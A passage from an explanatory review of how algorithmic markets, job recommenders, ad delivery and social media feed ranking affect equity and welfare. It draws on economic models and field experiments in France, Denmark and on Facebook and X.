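| High need, poorer | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Low need, richer | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Low need, poorer | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The market does better than the ration when the income gap is small, but much worse when the gap is large. With a large gap, the richer person with low need gets more than the poorer person with high need.

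Weitzman noted that a higher price, other things being equal, favours rationing, because differences in income then matter more. This is relevant to dynamic pricing in emergencies. If a storm leaves everybody in need of bottled water, needs are fairly uniform and prices are high, and the market is then at its worst at getting goods to the people who need them most. However, the model takes supply as fixed, and Weitzman acknowledged that supply could depend on the system chosen. A high price may persuade somebody to drive a lorry full of water into the area.

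He also compared prices only with the crudest kind of ration, because governments usually can't tell who needs what. A company with detailed data on its customers might do better than either method. But if the data show who is desperate, the company can charge those people less or more, and a company seeking profit would often charge them more.

### When a different price helps

Weitzman left out where the revenue goes, though he warned that this might be the most important consideration of all. *Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) includes it in a model of a planner who runs a single market and wants to help the people to whom money matters most. The planner can infer who they are only from the prices at which people are willing to trade.

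In an example from the working version, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) consider a market with as many sellers as buyers. Each seller has one unit of a good, and people's values for a unit are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Money is worth m times as much to a seller as to a buyer. Poor sellers accept low prices because they need the cash, even if they would rather keep the good.

Let m be 4. At the price that balances supply and demand, 0.2, 80% of sellers find a buyer, and total wellbeing is 0.64 per pair of buyer and seller. A minimum price of 0.5 cuts the share of sellers who trade to 50%. Every seller now wants to sell and half of them can't, yet total wellbeing rises to 0.875. The planner can raise it to 1 by charging buyers 0.5, paying 0.125 to those who sell, and dividing the difference equally among all the sellers. Half of the sellers still trade, but they are now the ones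 who value the good least.

Whether a minimum price helps depends on how much poorer the sellers are. In this example, it does more harm than good unless money is worth at least about 2.6 times as much to sellers as to buyers. Charging buyers more and sharing the proceeds helps if money is worth even slightly more to sellers.

A platform's commission also creates a gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive. In the planner's scheme, that gap is 75% of the buyer's price because m is 4. If a platform charged the same commission and the money went to owners who value it no more than the buyers do, total wellbeing would fall to 0.44, compared with 0.64 in the ordinary market. So a high commission can be the best way to help poor sellers, or it can make them much worse off, depending on who gets the money.

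Minimum prices are most useful when sellers differ greatly in how much they need money. An equal payment to every seller then goes partly to people who don't need it. A high price reaches the poorest sellers more directly, because they tend to be the most eager to sell at a given price. The same reasoning counts against price caps for buyers. People who buy at a given price tend to be those to whom money matters least, so a cap mostly helps people who don't need it, at least under the model's conditions. Price caps can still make sense if equal payments are impossible, for example because people would register as drivers just to collect them.

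An obvious objection is that the planner in this model has no income tax. Doligalski and colleagues add one and work out when markets should still be left alone. Besides the condition on work and preferences in the original theorem, they need three assumptions:

- People's tastes don't affect how much an extra pound is worth to them.
- Society has no reason to favour people because of their tastes.
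- Tastes are unrelated to earning ability.

If any one of these fails, interfering in the market can help even when the income tax is as good as it can be. Healthcare is their example. If people differed only in earning ability, those who bought a lot of healthcare would be rich, and taxing their income would be the best way to redistribute. But people also buy healthcare because they are ill. Someone who earns little, is seriously ill and buys only a little care badly needs money. An income tax can't distinguish this person from a healthy person with the same income, but a subsidy for the first few units of care can. In their model, the best policy is to subsidise small purchases and tax large ones.

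This result refutes the claim that redistribution through markets is always wasteful. It doesn't show how large the benefit would be, because the detailed results come from a simplified economy in which some people can't earn at all and everyone else has the same earning ability.

Kaplow and Shavell had already accepted that exceptions exist but denied that they generally favour the poor. Yachting takes a lot of time, so harsher accident rules for yachts would make leisure less attractive to the rich and offset some of the income tax's discouragement of work. Private jets save time, so the same reasoning might justify gentler rules for them. The exceptions depend on details of each market that a company's pricing team would rarely know. That is a good reason to doubt that every algorithm should favour poorer users, but it doesn't justify ignoring equity in a market where need is easy to see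 and transfers are unlikely.

### Rights as limits

The tax argument is about income, and Kaplow and Shavell explicitly exclude payments people are entitled to because they deserve them. Human rights need separate treatment, because a hiring system that rejects applicants for their race wrongs them even if the government later sends them a cheque.

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, treat respect for rights as a constraint. States must protect people's rights, companies should respect them wherever they operate, and victims should have access to a remedy. A company can't offset a violation in one part of its business by doing good in another.

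A weighted sum allows gains to some people to offset losses to others. Suppose a data broker can sell a patient's record of visits to a clinic. The patient would lose 1,000 units of wellbeing, and 100,000 shoppers would each gain 0.02 units from slightly more relevant advertisements. The gains add up to 2,000, so software that maximises the sum sells the record. A bigger penalty for violating privacy would only raise the number of shoppers needed to justify the sale, whereas a constraint against selling such records would rule it out however many shoppers gained.

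Rights are hard to treat as fixed limits because protecting them takes resources, and people have to decide how much to spend. Every car journey carries some risk to life, so a ride-hailing company that refused to accept any such risk would have to close. Rights can also conflict, as when Airbnb inferred guests' race to measure discrimination, which many people would consider an intrusion on privacy. Rights to healthcare, education and an adequate standard of living are even harder to treat as fixed limits. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights asks each state to realise such rights progressively, using the maximum of its available resources, which sounds more like an objective than a constraint. Weitzman called goods of this kind "natural right goods" and compared how well prices and rations distribute them.

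Defenders of constraints can reply that violating a right differs from being slow to fulfil it. A company may need years to make its service accessible to every disabled customer, but it can refrain from selling clinic records without spending anything. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreversible. It still has to set priorities, but it does so by how badly people suffer rather than how much money is at stake.

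That reply works well for clear prohibitions. For matters of degree, such as how much risk is acceptable or how little a driver may earn, someone has to weigh costs and benefits when setting the limit, even if the software then treats it as absolute. Governments have begun to set such limits, for instance in the treaty and the EU directive on platform work that a later section discusses.

### Who chooses the objective

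Kasy's central question is who gets to make these choices. To evaluate a policy, he multiplies its effect on each person by a welfare weight, which expresses how much that person's gains and losses count, and adds up the results. In the example with the £40 and £10 bids, adding up pounds gives both people the same weight, and the good goes to the richer person. If each pound counts ten times as much for the poorer person, the bids become 40 and 100, and the poorer person gets the good. Neither set of weights is neutral, and software that maximises revenue uses equal weights without anyone having argued for them.

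Kasy also suggests working backwards from a decision to the weights that would justify it, as a measure of whose interests have power behind them. When the dispatcher gives all ten trips to driver A, A gains 4.75 completed trips compared with an even split and B loses 4.5. If only the drivers' incomes matter, justifying this requires that a pound for B count at most 1.06 times as much as a pound for A. Few people would give so little extra weight to a driver with no work.

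He expects little from appeals to companies' ethics. If companies maximise profit, they will act on ethical concerns only when doing so is profitable or at least costs nothing. He therefore looks to outside pressure, such as strikes, boycotts, lawsuits, journalism and regulation. His larger aim is for the people affected by the decisions to have democratic control over algorithms' objectives and over the data and computers needed to pursue them.

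In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) makes a related criticism of research on fair algorithms. He imagines a company that promotes the employees its software predicts will contribute most to profits. The software passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and that the other will have to care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that there was no discrimination, since the software maximised profit as intended. Many formal definitions of fairness would support the economist. One requires that the people selected from each group be equally productive on average. When productivity is either high or low and the software predicts it perfectly, the most profitable decisions satisfy this definition, however unequal the results. In that case, adding the definition to the software as a constraint would not change its decisions.

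Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe raised three objections to definitions like this one. The definitions treat inequality as legitimate if it reflects merit, and they measure merit by what serves the decision maker. They look at one decision in isolation, although unequal treatment in one place might make up for a disadvantage elsewhere. They also compare groups, so they miss inequality within a group. Kasy proposes to ask instead how a decision affects people's welfare and to give more weight to those who are worse off.

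But this would require the company to know how much a promotion would improve each employee's life. It could also justify treating people differently because of their race, which many regard as a violation of rights in itself. Kasy illustrates this conflict with a second imaginary case, in which a university sets different admission thresholds for different groups to correct for underrepresentation, and an auditor concludes that its algorithm is biased against a white applicant. Kasy accepts that bias in the narrow sense is still worth studying, because it is one of the ways inequality arises.

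Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) argue in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* that a fairness rule can be irrelevant when the objective itself is unjust. A rule might ensure that Uber drivers of every race and sex earn similar amounts, but if the software also keeps all their wages as low as possible, the rule just distributes low wages evenly. They add that even companies that want to do better may lack the information they need. Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, had no way to get feedback from residents who didn't use it but whose streets filled with its users' cars.

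Some of those residents reported false road closures to make Waze send the traffic elsewhere, and some Uber drivers switched off their apps together to push up fares. Overdorf and colleagues want researchers to develop better tools for this kind of resistance. Such tools would help people whom nobody else represents, but nothing guarantees that the right people would use them. The diverted traffic moves to other streets, probably in less organised neighbourhoods, and riders pay the higher fares.

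Democratic control faces a version of the problem that Kaplow and Shavell raised about courts. If voters won't support higher taxes on the rich, it isn't obvious why they would support dispatch software that redistributes less efficiently. Majorities can also neglect minorities, which is one reason to have rights as constraints. Kasy would presumably answer the first point by saying that control shouldn't rest only with national electorates. Drivers might well choose a different dispatch rule if they could vote on it, though riders would want a vote too.

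The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that market prices gather knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no committee could collect. Thornton and Danaher, in *On the wisdom of algorithmic markets*, doubt that prices set by a platform's algorithm do the same. If they are right, Hayek's argument is a much weaker defence of companies such as Uber than of ordinary markets, because a central planner already sets the price. The dispute is then about who that planner should answer to.

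van Basshuysen (2022), in *Markets, Market Algorithms, and Algorithmic Bias*, makes a similar point about economists, who used to see markets as arising spontaneously and now design them for particular purposes. He concludes that the ethical debate should move from whether markets belong in some area of life to how to design their algorithms, and in particular how to deal with bias.

The design of a matching market can determine who benefits even when it does not affect efficiency. Suppose worker 1 prefers firm 1 and worker 2 prefers firm 2, while firm 1 prefers worker 2 and firm 2 prefers worker 1. In the standard matching algorithm, one side makes offers and the other accepts or rejects them. If the workers make the offers, both workers get their first choice and both firms get their second. If the firms make the offers, the reverse happens. Either way, everyone has a match, and no worker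 and firm would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. A designer whose only objective is to produce such matches has no reason to prefer either version, so the choice between them is about who should benefit. The tax argument does not apply here, because both versions are equally efficient.

van Basshuysen proposes transparency as a goal of market design, so that people can at least see such choices and argue about them. This is a modest demand, but publishing the rules helps most those who understand them. *Gendered Navigation of Advice and Suboptimal Behavior in Matching Algorithms*, which examines the system that assigns new doctors to training posts, suggests that men may be more likely than women to seek extra advice on how the algorithm works. According to INFORMS's *Fair Matching Systems Can Still Produce Unequal Outcomes, New Research Finds*, many students in such a system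 said their institutions had told them little more than to rank programmes by their true preferences. The researchers recommend simulations, interactive exercises and repeated training.

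## Field experiments on job recommendations and job advertisements

Employment services in several countries use software to recommend vacancies to unemployed people. The software usually ranks vacancies by how likely a person is to click, apply or get the job, and does not account for how much better off the job would make them. Services can test the software by randomly assigning people lists from different algorithms and recording what they do, so job recommendations provide some of the best evidence on how much harm omitting a value does in practice. In two French experiments, leaving out how much a job would improve a person's life did only modest harm. In Denmark, failing to account for the other people who received the same advice was a bigger mistake, because the advice stopped helping once most job seekers had it.

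### The value of a recommendation

Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, model a person who looks at vacancies one at a time and decides whether to apply. Applying takes effort and rejection hurts, so a long shot is worthwhile only if the job is very good. The surplus, Δ, is the difference between how good a job is and how good it would have to be to justify an application at those odds. The value of showing someone the vacancy is then

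p × σ × log(1 + exp(Δ/σ))

where p is the chance that an application succeeds and the logarithm is natural. People's tastes vary in ways the software can't see, and σ measures by how much. Because of this variation, even a job with a negative surplus has some value, since a few people will like it more than the software expects.

The table applies the formula to three jobs, with σ set to 1.

| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
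|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an application succeeds | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Surplus | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Chance that the person applies | 88% | 62% | 27% |
| Chance that the person applies and gets the job | 9% | 25% | 24% |
| Value of the recommendation | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

For job A, the calculation is 0.1 × log(1 + e²), or 0.1 × 2.13. Software that ranks jobs by predicted applications puts A first, although nine in ten applications for it fail. Ranking only by the chance of success puts C first, which most people don't want. Job B is the best recommendation, because people like it reasonably well and have a reasonable chance of getting it. An application shows that a job was worth applying for, but not how much the person stood to gain. This is a mild form of the inversion problem.

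Ranking jobs by expected hires also puts B first, but only narrowly. If C's chance of success were 0.95 and nothing else changed, C would produce slightly more hires than B but still be worth less to the job seeker, because ranking by hires undervalues jobs that people are keen on. This matters less when few people apply. If only one person in 200 applies for a typical recommended job, the correction for keenness is about a quarter of one per cent, so ranking by expected hires is almost the same as ranking by welfare.

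### Two experiments in France

Bied and colleagues worked with France Travail, the French public employment service, and began with two ways of ranking vacancies. The criteria-based ranking compares each vacancy with what the job seeker asked for, giving occupation and skills about a third of the weight each and location a tenth. The hiring predictor is a neural network trained on past hires. The two rankings differ a great deal. In a comparison covering almost 19,000 transport and logistics vacancies, the hiring predictor's top-ranked vacancy for a person came about 2,000th on average in the criteria-based ranking, while the top criteria-based vacancy came about 4,400th in the hiring predictor's ranking.

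In March 2022 the researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, of whom 18,947 took part. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five algorithms and saw ten vacancies from it. Two of the algorithms were the original rankings, and the other three were mixtures of them. The most successful mixture took vacancies that at least one ranking rated highly, kept the half with the best hiring chances, and sorted those by the person's criteria.

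People clicked on 4.2% of the criteria-based recommendations. The mixture raised this by 0.64 percentage points, or about 15%, and the hiring predictor by 0.46. Job seekers also rated the mixture's vacancies slightly higher, at about 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.2. They applied for only 0.45% of the criteria-based recommendations. The hiring predictor raised this by 0.07 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Only three people got a job through the recommendations, far too few to compare the algorithms on hires.

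The second experiment took place in June 2023, with 150,000 invitations and 30,973 participants. It kept the two original rankings, with the hiring predictor retrained on newer data, and added four algorithms:

- an application predictor, which ranks vacancies by how likely the person is to apply
- a combined predictor, which predicts hires but also draws on the person's criteria and on predicted applications
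- a mixture of the combined predictor and the criteria-based ranking
- a hiring predictor built with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, to check whether the type of model mattered more than the objective

The application predictor raised the click rate by 1.3 percentage points over the criteria-based ranking, the combined predictor by 1.2 and the original hiring predictor by 0.7. The application and combined predictors also drew about twice as many applications as the criteria-based ranking. There were again too few hires to tell whether the rankings differed in their effect on hiring.

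The researchers therefore estimated welfare indirectly. Using data from half of the participants, they estimated how the algorithms' scores relate to a person's chances of applying and of getting the job. They used these estimates to calculate the value of the lists that the other half had received, and repeated this with 500 different random splits. They also worked out which ten vacancies would have had the highest value for each person. The last column of the table sets the value of that best possible list at 100.

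| Algorithm | Chance that the person applies | Chance that an application succeeds | Estimated welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria-based ranking | 0.25% | 0.43% | 24 |
| Hiring predictor (XGBoost) | 0.49% | 1.14% | 61 |
| Hiring predictor (original) | 0.44% | 1.38% | 63 |
| Mixture | 0.55% | 1.54% | 73 |
| Application predictor | 0.68% | 1.36% | 83 |
| Combined predictor | 0.60% | 1.87% | 91 |
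| Best possible list | 0.66% | 1.94% | 100 |

An algorithm that ranked jobs only by predicted applications achieved 83% of the welfare available. Bied and colleagues call the gap between behaviour-based and welfare-based rankings positive but modest. The application predictor also did more than three times as well as the criteria-based ranking, whose weights people had set by hand. In this market, software that maximised applications as a proxy improved welfare a great deal before the difference between the two began to matter.

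The loss is smaller than in the three-job example, where recommending A instead of B gives up 45% of the value. Hiring chances range from 0.1 to 0.9 in that example but differed much less on the real lists, and people seem to have considered their odds when applying. Bied and colleagues warn that the gap could be much larger where recommendations influence applications more strongly. That might happen on a site where people can apply with one click.

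These welfare figures depend heavily on the model, which assumes that people know their chances and apply only when it is worthwhile. Someone who applies for everything in a panic, or who greatly overestimates their chances, breaks that assumption. The experiments therefore test whether applications are a good guide to the size of people's gains, but not the more worrying possibility that people apply for jobs they will regret taking.

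The measure may also favour the newer algorithms, because the researchers built it from the algorithms' own scores. Their estimate of hiring chances relies almost entirely on the combined predictor's score, and their estimate of applications relies most on the application predictor's. About one recommendation in 10,000 led to a hire, which implies that the estimates of success are based on only around 30 hires. I trust the large gap between the criteria-based ranking and the rest more than the order of the top two.

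Neither experiment included a group that received no recommendations, so the results show how the algorithms compare but not whether any of them got more people into work. About four in five of those invited didn't take part, and those who did received a single email. The objective also counts only the welfare of job seekers, so if a better list led to fifty unsuitable applications, it would leave out the time the employer would spend reading them.

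### Congestion

The French software ranked vacancies for each person separately, as if nobody else were looking for work. This can go wrong when many people receive similar lists. Suppose ten people with similar skills all apply for job B, which has one opening. Each has a 0.1 chance at most, instead of the 0.4 the software predicted. The value of the recommendation falls from 0.39 to about 0.10, which is worse than either A or C. Each person would have done better to apply for C, but only if the other nine weren't also advised to apply for it.

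This loss is called congestion. Employers can cause it too, by using the same hiring software and pursuing the same few applicants, as a later section discusses. Unlike the harms in the mathematical models, where the objective keeps rising while something else falls, congestion lowers the objective itself. The software's predictions are correct when a few users follow them but become false when everyone does.

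A trial can detect this only if it varies how many people in an area receive advice. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that did so with 92,098 people, everyone in Denmark who was receiving unemployment insurance benefits on 17 March 2019. The advice appeared on the public employment service's website, which they had to visit at least once a week. One group saw the number of vacancies within 50 km in their chosen occupations. A second group saw up to three alternative occupations, which the software selected from the moves that unemployed people in similar occupations had made most often. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the website.

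The researchers also randomly varied the share of job seekers who received the advice in each municipality. In 10 of Denmark's 98 municipalities nobody received it, in 44 about 60% of job seekers did, and in the other 44 about 90% did. People often look for work in the next town, so the researchers calculated the share for each municipality and its neighbours together, which ranged from 10% to 91%.

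Where the share was below half, people who saw either kind of advice worked about 9.5% more hours over the following year than the control group, or roughly 75 extra hours, and earned about 8.5% more. Seeing both kinds helped slightly less, perhaps because the vacancy counts encouraged people to focus on their usual occupations while the suggestions encouraged them to look beyond them. Where the share was between 50% and 75%, most of the gain disappeared. Above 75%, people who saw advice did no better than those who didn't.

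A small pilot would therefore have shown a gain that a national launch couldn't produce. An ordinary national trial would have misled people in the other direction. When Altmann and colleagues ignored geography and compared people with and without advice, the vacancy counts raised hours worked by 2.2% over the year and the suggested occupations had no clear effect.

Application records support congestion as the explanation. In areas where few people received advice, the recipients applied for less crowded occupations. As the share of recipients rose, they faced more competition, presumably from one another. People without advice were not harmed, and may have benefited slightly as recipients applied for other occupations.

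The comparison between areas is less reliable than the one between individuals, because there are far fewer areas than people. But the researchers checked people who had been unemployed a year earlier and found no sign that areas with more advice had done better or worse before the experiment. The crowding weakened over the year, so people may have adjusted. The data cover 12 months and end as the pandemic began, so we don't know whether the gains would have returned in a second or third year.

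### Adding congestion to the objective

The obvious remedy is to choose recommendations for all job seekers together. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, tried this with La Bonne Boîte, a French government website that lists firms likely to hire, even without an advertised vacancy. The researchers chose recommendations to maximise total expected employment in each local area. Their model favours firms with strong hiring forecasts and penalises recommendations that require a change of occupation. It also assumes that each further application to the same firm produces fewer extra hires than the one before, so it spreads job seekers across firms.

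In November and December 2019, about 534,000 job seekers received more than 2.4 million emails with links to some of roughly 39,000 firms. Another 267,000 people formed the control group. After four months, the emails had no clear effect on whether people found work. The share who found a short-term job rose by 0.14 percentage points from a base of 15%, an increase of about 1%, but this could be chance (p = 0.09).

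The recommendations seem to have been good. About one in 143 applications to recommended firms succeeded, compared with an estimated one in 386 if people had applied across all the firms on the website. But few people acted on the emails. Recipients applied to about 7.3% of the firms recommended to them, and would have applied to about 6.2% of those firms without the emails.

This weak response also makes the trial a poor test of the remedy. One extra application for every hundred recommendations is unlikely to overwhelm an employer, even if the algorithm ignores congestion. Behaghel and colleagues recommended some firms about twice as often as others and found that the success rate fell as applications rose, but the estimate is imprecise. Their trial shows that such a system can be run for hundreds of thousands of people. They didn't compare it with a system that ignored congestion, however,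 so we don't know how much accounting for congestion helps.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit, because two-thirds of the job seekers in each area were selected for emails and could have taken jobs that people in the control group would otherwise have had. The Danish results suggest that this isn't inevitable, since people without advice didn't lose out there. But neither trial established whether employers created additional jobs or filled the same jobs with different people, so it's unclear whether better recommendations would reduce unemployment as a whole.

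### Who benefits from the advice

If advice works best when only some people receive it, the employment service has to decide who gets it. This choice about equity may be unusually easy, because the Danish advice seemed to help people with worse job prospects most. In areas where few people received advice, the suggested occupations raised working hours about four times as much for people whose usual occupations had few vacancies per job seeker as for people with better prospects. Vacancy counts helped people who had been out of work for more than 109 days, the median, more than the recently unemployed.

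A separate trial supports giving priority to the long-term unemployed. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026), in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, added automatic suggestions of suitable occupations to an online job search platform. The suggestions made long-term unemployed people considerably more likely to find a stable job and to reach a given level of earnings, and the effects were larger for those who had been unemployed longer. An employment service that gave priority to the long-term unemployed could help those most in need while limiting congestion. There is little sign here of the conflict between equity and efficiency that Kaplow and Shavell worried about.

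In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated school recommendations in New York and found that congestion did the most harm to applicants with the fewest good options nearby. The same could be true for job seekers in towns with few employers, but the job trials described here didn't test for it.

The evidence on differences between women and men is less settled. An earlier version of the La Bonne Boîte study, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2022), reported that the emails raised job finding among women by 2%. The 2024 version analysed the people who were still unemployed when the emails went out. It found limited signs of a larger effect for women but no significant differences between groups, so it would be unwise to rely on the earlier figure.

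Software that learns from past hires can also recommend different jobs to women and men. The French hiring predictor's inputs include sex and children. Bied and colleagues list fairness as a central problem for future work, and several of them have studied gender gaps in these recommendations. Shuo Zhang and Peter Kuhn tested for such gaps on Chinese job boards by creating pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in gender. Most recommendations were the same for both, but the jobs shown only to women offered lower wages on average, and their advertisements used more stereotypically feminine language.

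Maximising job seekers' welfare might not close these gaps. Suppose a haulage company offers job B and prefers men, so a man who applies has a 0.4 chance of success and an equally qualified woman has a 0.2 chance. Even if the surplus is the same for both, recommending B is worth 0.39 to the man and 0.19 to the woman. Software that maximises each person's welfare then recommends B to him and job C to her, because C is worth 0.28 to her.

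The prediction is correct and the recommendation is in her interest, given how the company behaves. But such recommendations also leave the company with fewer applications from women and less reason to change. A recommender that serves each person well can therefore preserve discrimination it did not create. Removing sex from the data may not help much, since occupation, working hours and career breaks reveal a good deal about it. The service could give equally qualified women and men similar access to well-paid vacancies, but it would then send some women to employers who are likely to reject them.

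### Who sees a job advertisement

Job seekers know that an employment service is sending them recommendations, but someone who is never shown a job advertisement on social media has no way of knowing that it exists. Employers pay the platform to show their advertisements, and software decides who sees them. Each time a person opens a page, the platform runs an automatic auction among advertisers. The winner depends on both the bids and the platform's predictions of how that person will respond.

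A job advertisement can reach mostly men even if the employer asks for an audience of both sexes. One reason is that it can cost more to show advertisements to women. Suppose other advertisers, such as clothing shops, bid heavily for women's attention, so that showing a job advertisement to 1,000 women costs £8 and showing it to 1,000 men costs £5. With a budget of £400, the software can buy 80,000 views by men, but only 65,000 views if it spends half the money on each group. Software that maximises views therefore chooses men, even though sex is not part of its objective. Women would have to click 60% more often than men for each click to cost the same.

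The other reason is learned skew. Suppose women and men cost the same to reach, but the software predicts from past behaviour that 12 in 1,000 men and 10 in 1,000 women will click. It can then get more clicks by showing the ad to more men. As with the two drivers in the earlier example, a small difference in predictions can produce a large difference in outcomes. In practice, rising prices limit this effect as the software buys more of the same audience.

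*Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, gives evidence that the cost of reaching people can skew who sees an advertisement. They ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries and targeted it at both men and women. Men saw it over 20% more often than women. Women who saw it were more likely to click than men, so a lack of interest among women doesn't explain the result. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that young women were more expensive to reach because so many advertisers wanted their attention.

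In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali and colleagues examined how an advertisement's content affects who sees it. They bought Facebook advertisements for different jobs with the same targeting. The advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, while those for lumber jobs reached one that was 90% male. To test whether users' reactions caused this, they also made images almost transparent, so that people couldn't see them but software could still classify them. The advertisements still reached different audiences, so the platform must have been using the images themselves to predict who would be interested.

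Differences like these might still reflect who is qualified for which job. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) addressed this by comparing pairs of jobs that require similar qualifications but are held by different proportions of women. The researchers paired advertisements for software engineers at Netflix and Nvidia, for sales staff at a jeweller and a car dealer, and for two delivery driver jobs. Both advertisements in a pair targeted the same gender-balanced audience, so the higher cost of reaching women should have affected both about equally. A difference in who saw them therefore points to skew learned by the delivery algorithm.

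Facebook showed the two advertisements to significantly different proportions of women in all three kinds of job. LinkedIn showed no significant difference in two of the three. This suggests that large platforms can deliver job advertisements without much learned skew, though a test can miss a small difference. The design rules out qualifications as an explanation, but not a difference in interest. If women are more likely to respond to the jeweller's advertisement, software that maximises responses will show it to more of them.

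The remedy depends on the kind of skew. An employer could counter cost-driven skew by setting separate budgets for women and men, although rules against targeting job advertisements by sex may forbid this. Separate budgets would also offset learned skew, but the employer would first have to know that it existed, and only the platform can see the predictions. More accurate predictions of who clicks wouldn't necessarily help, since they can be just as unequal. The platform would have to give balance some weight in the objective or impose it as a constraint.

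The audits measured who saw the advertisements, and the platforms have had years to change their software since. It is harder to establish how much the skew affects women's jobs and pay. A woman who misses one of a hundred similar advertisements loses very little, but she may lose a lot if the best employers in her field recruit mainly through one platform. The effect could also grow over time, because if fewer women see an advertisement, fewer apply, and the software then has more evidence that the job appeals to men. To measure this growth, researchers would have to follow the same employers and applicants for years, with the platform's cooperation.

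## Field experiments on social media and content ranking

The platforms that decide who sees a job advertisement also choose the posts around it, mostly those a user is likely to react to. Critics say this rewards anger and turns people against each other. Researchers have tested this by reordering posts in real people's feeds. When they moved hostile political posts down, people felt slightly warmer towards their political opponents, and the platforms lost little engagement. Showing the newest posts first reduced engagement more and did less good.

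### How a feed is ranked

Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads a few hundred. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) describes how platforms choose which posts to show. The software removes clearly illegal material, selects candidate posts and ranks them. To rank them, it predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), Twitter predicted ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, including reposting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

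X's feed algorithm gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). The table applies these two weights to three imaginary posts and ignores all other reactions.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 10% | 0.5% | 0.24 |
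| News report on the town budget | 3% | 0.2% | 0.08 |
| Insult aimed at the user's party | 1% | 2% | 0.55 |

The insult ranks first, although the user is ten times as likely to like the photo. An angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged this problem in August 2026 but said X had already dealt with it, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. X had given the reply prediction a 15-fold boost for friends' posts. If the boost multiplies the reply term, the photo's score rises to about 2.1 and the photo moves to the top.

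Such a score leaves out whether the user will be glad afterwards to have seen the post. It also leaves out diversity. The software scores each post separately, so ten similar posts can all score well, though platforms often add rules to stop one account from filling the feed. The score doesn't account for how much people trust each other, or for the safety of people outside the platform whom a post puts in danger. Twitter's published weights subtracted points for posts that a user was likely to report, but most people who regret reading something don't report it.

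### What users say they want

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings normally vary, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) They also made users feel worse about the other side, by 0.17. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Engagement was therefore a weak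 guide to what users wanted overall, and it was misleading for political tweets.

The researchers also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so they had rated. It contained less anger and more happiness. It also had fewer attacks on the user's own side, but attacks on opponents were about as common as before, and the effect on how users felt about the other side didn't change significantly. A platform could therefore add satisfaction to its objective and still do little for social trust. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, attacks became much rarer. Nobody used either feed, so the study can't show how much engagement a platform would lose by using them.

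Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap in autumn 2024. They asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and had a language model label the values that posts expressed. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15).

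Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, while replies did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, so the heavy weight on them may explain much of the gap. If so, better weights would help even if the platform kept maximising engagement. This explanation is tentative, because the usable data on reactions came from only 149 people and nobody changed the weights to see what would happen.

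People also disagree about ranking itself. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of US respondents preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one. The heaviest users preferred the algorithm, by 44% to 38%. They presumably produce most of the clicks the software learns from, so a platform that relies on clicks will tend to underestimate how many people would prefer a chronological feed.

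### Putting the newest posts first

The best-known experiments on feeds took place during the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. In one experiment, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform, a randomly chosen minority got a chronological feed for three months while the rest kept the usual one. This group spent less time on the platforms, about a fifth less on Facebook, but their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party didn't measurably change. Other experiments removed reshared posts or cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change affected attitudes.

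These results are evidence against the idea that engagement ranking quickly makes people hate their opponents. They don't rule out harm from ranking, because switching to a chronological feed does more than remove hostile posts. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed may have been less harmful than usual.

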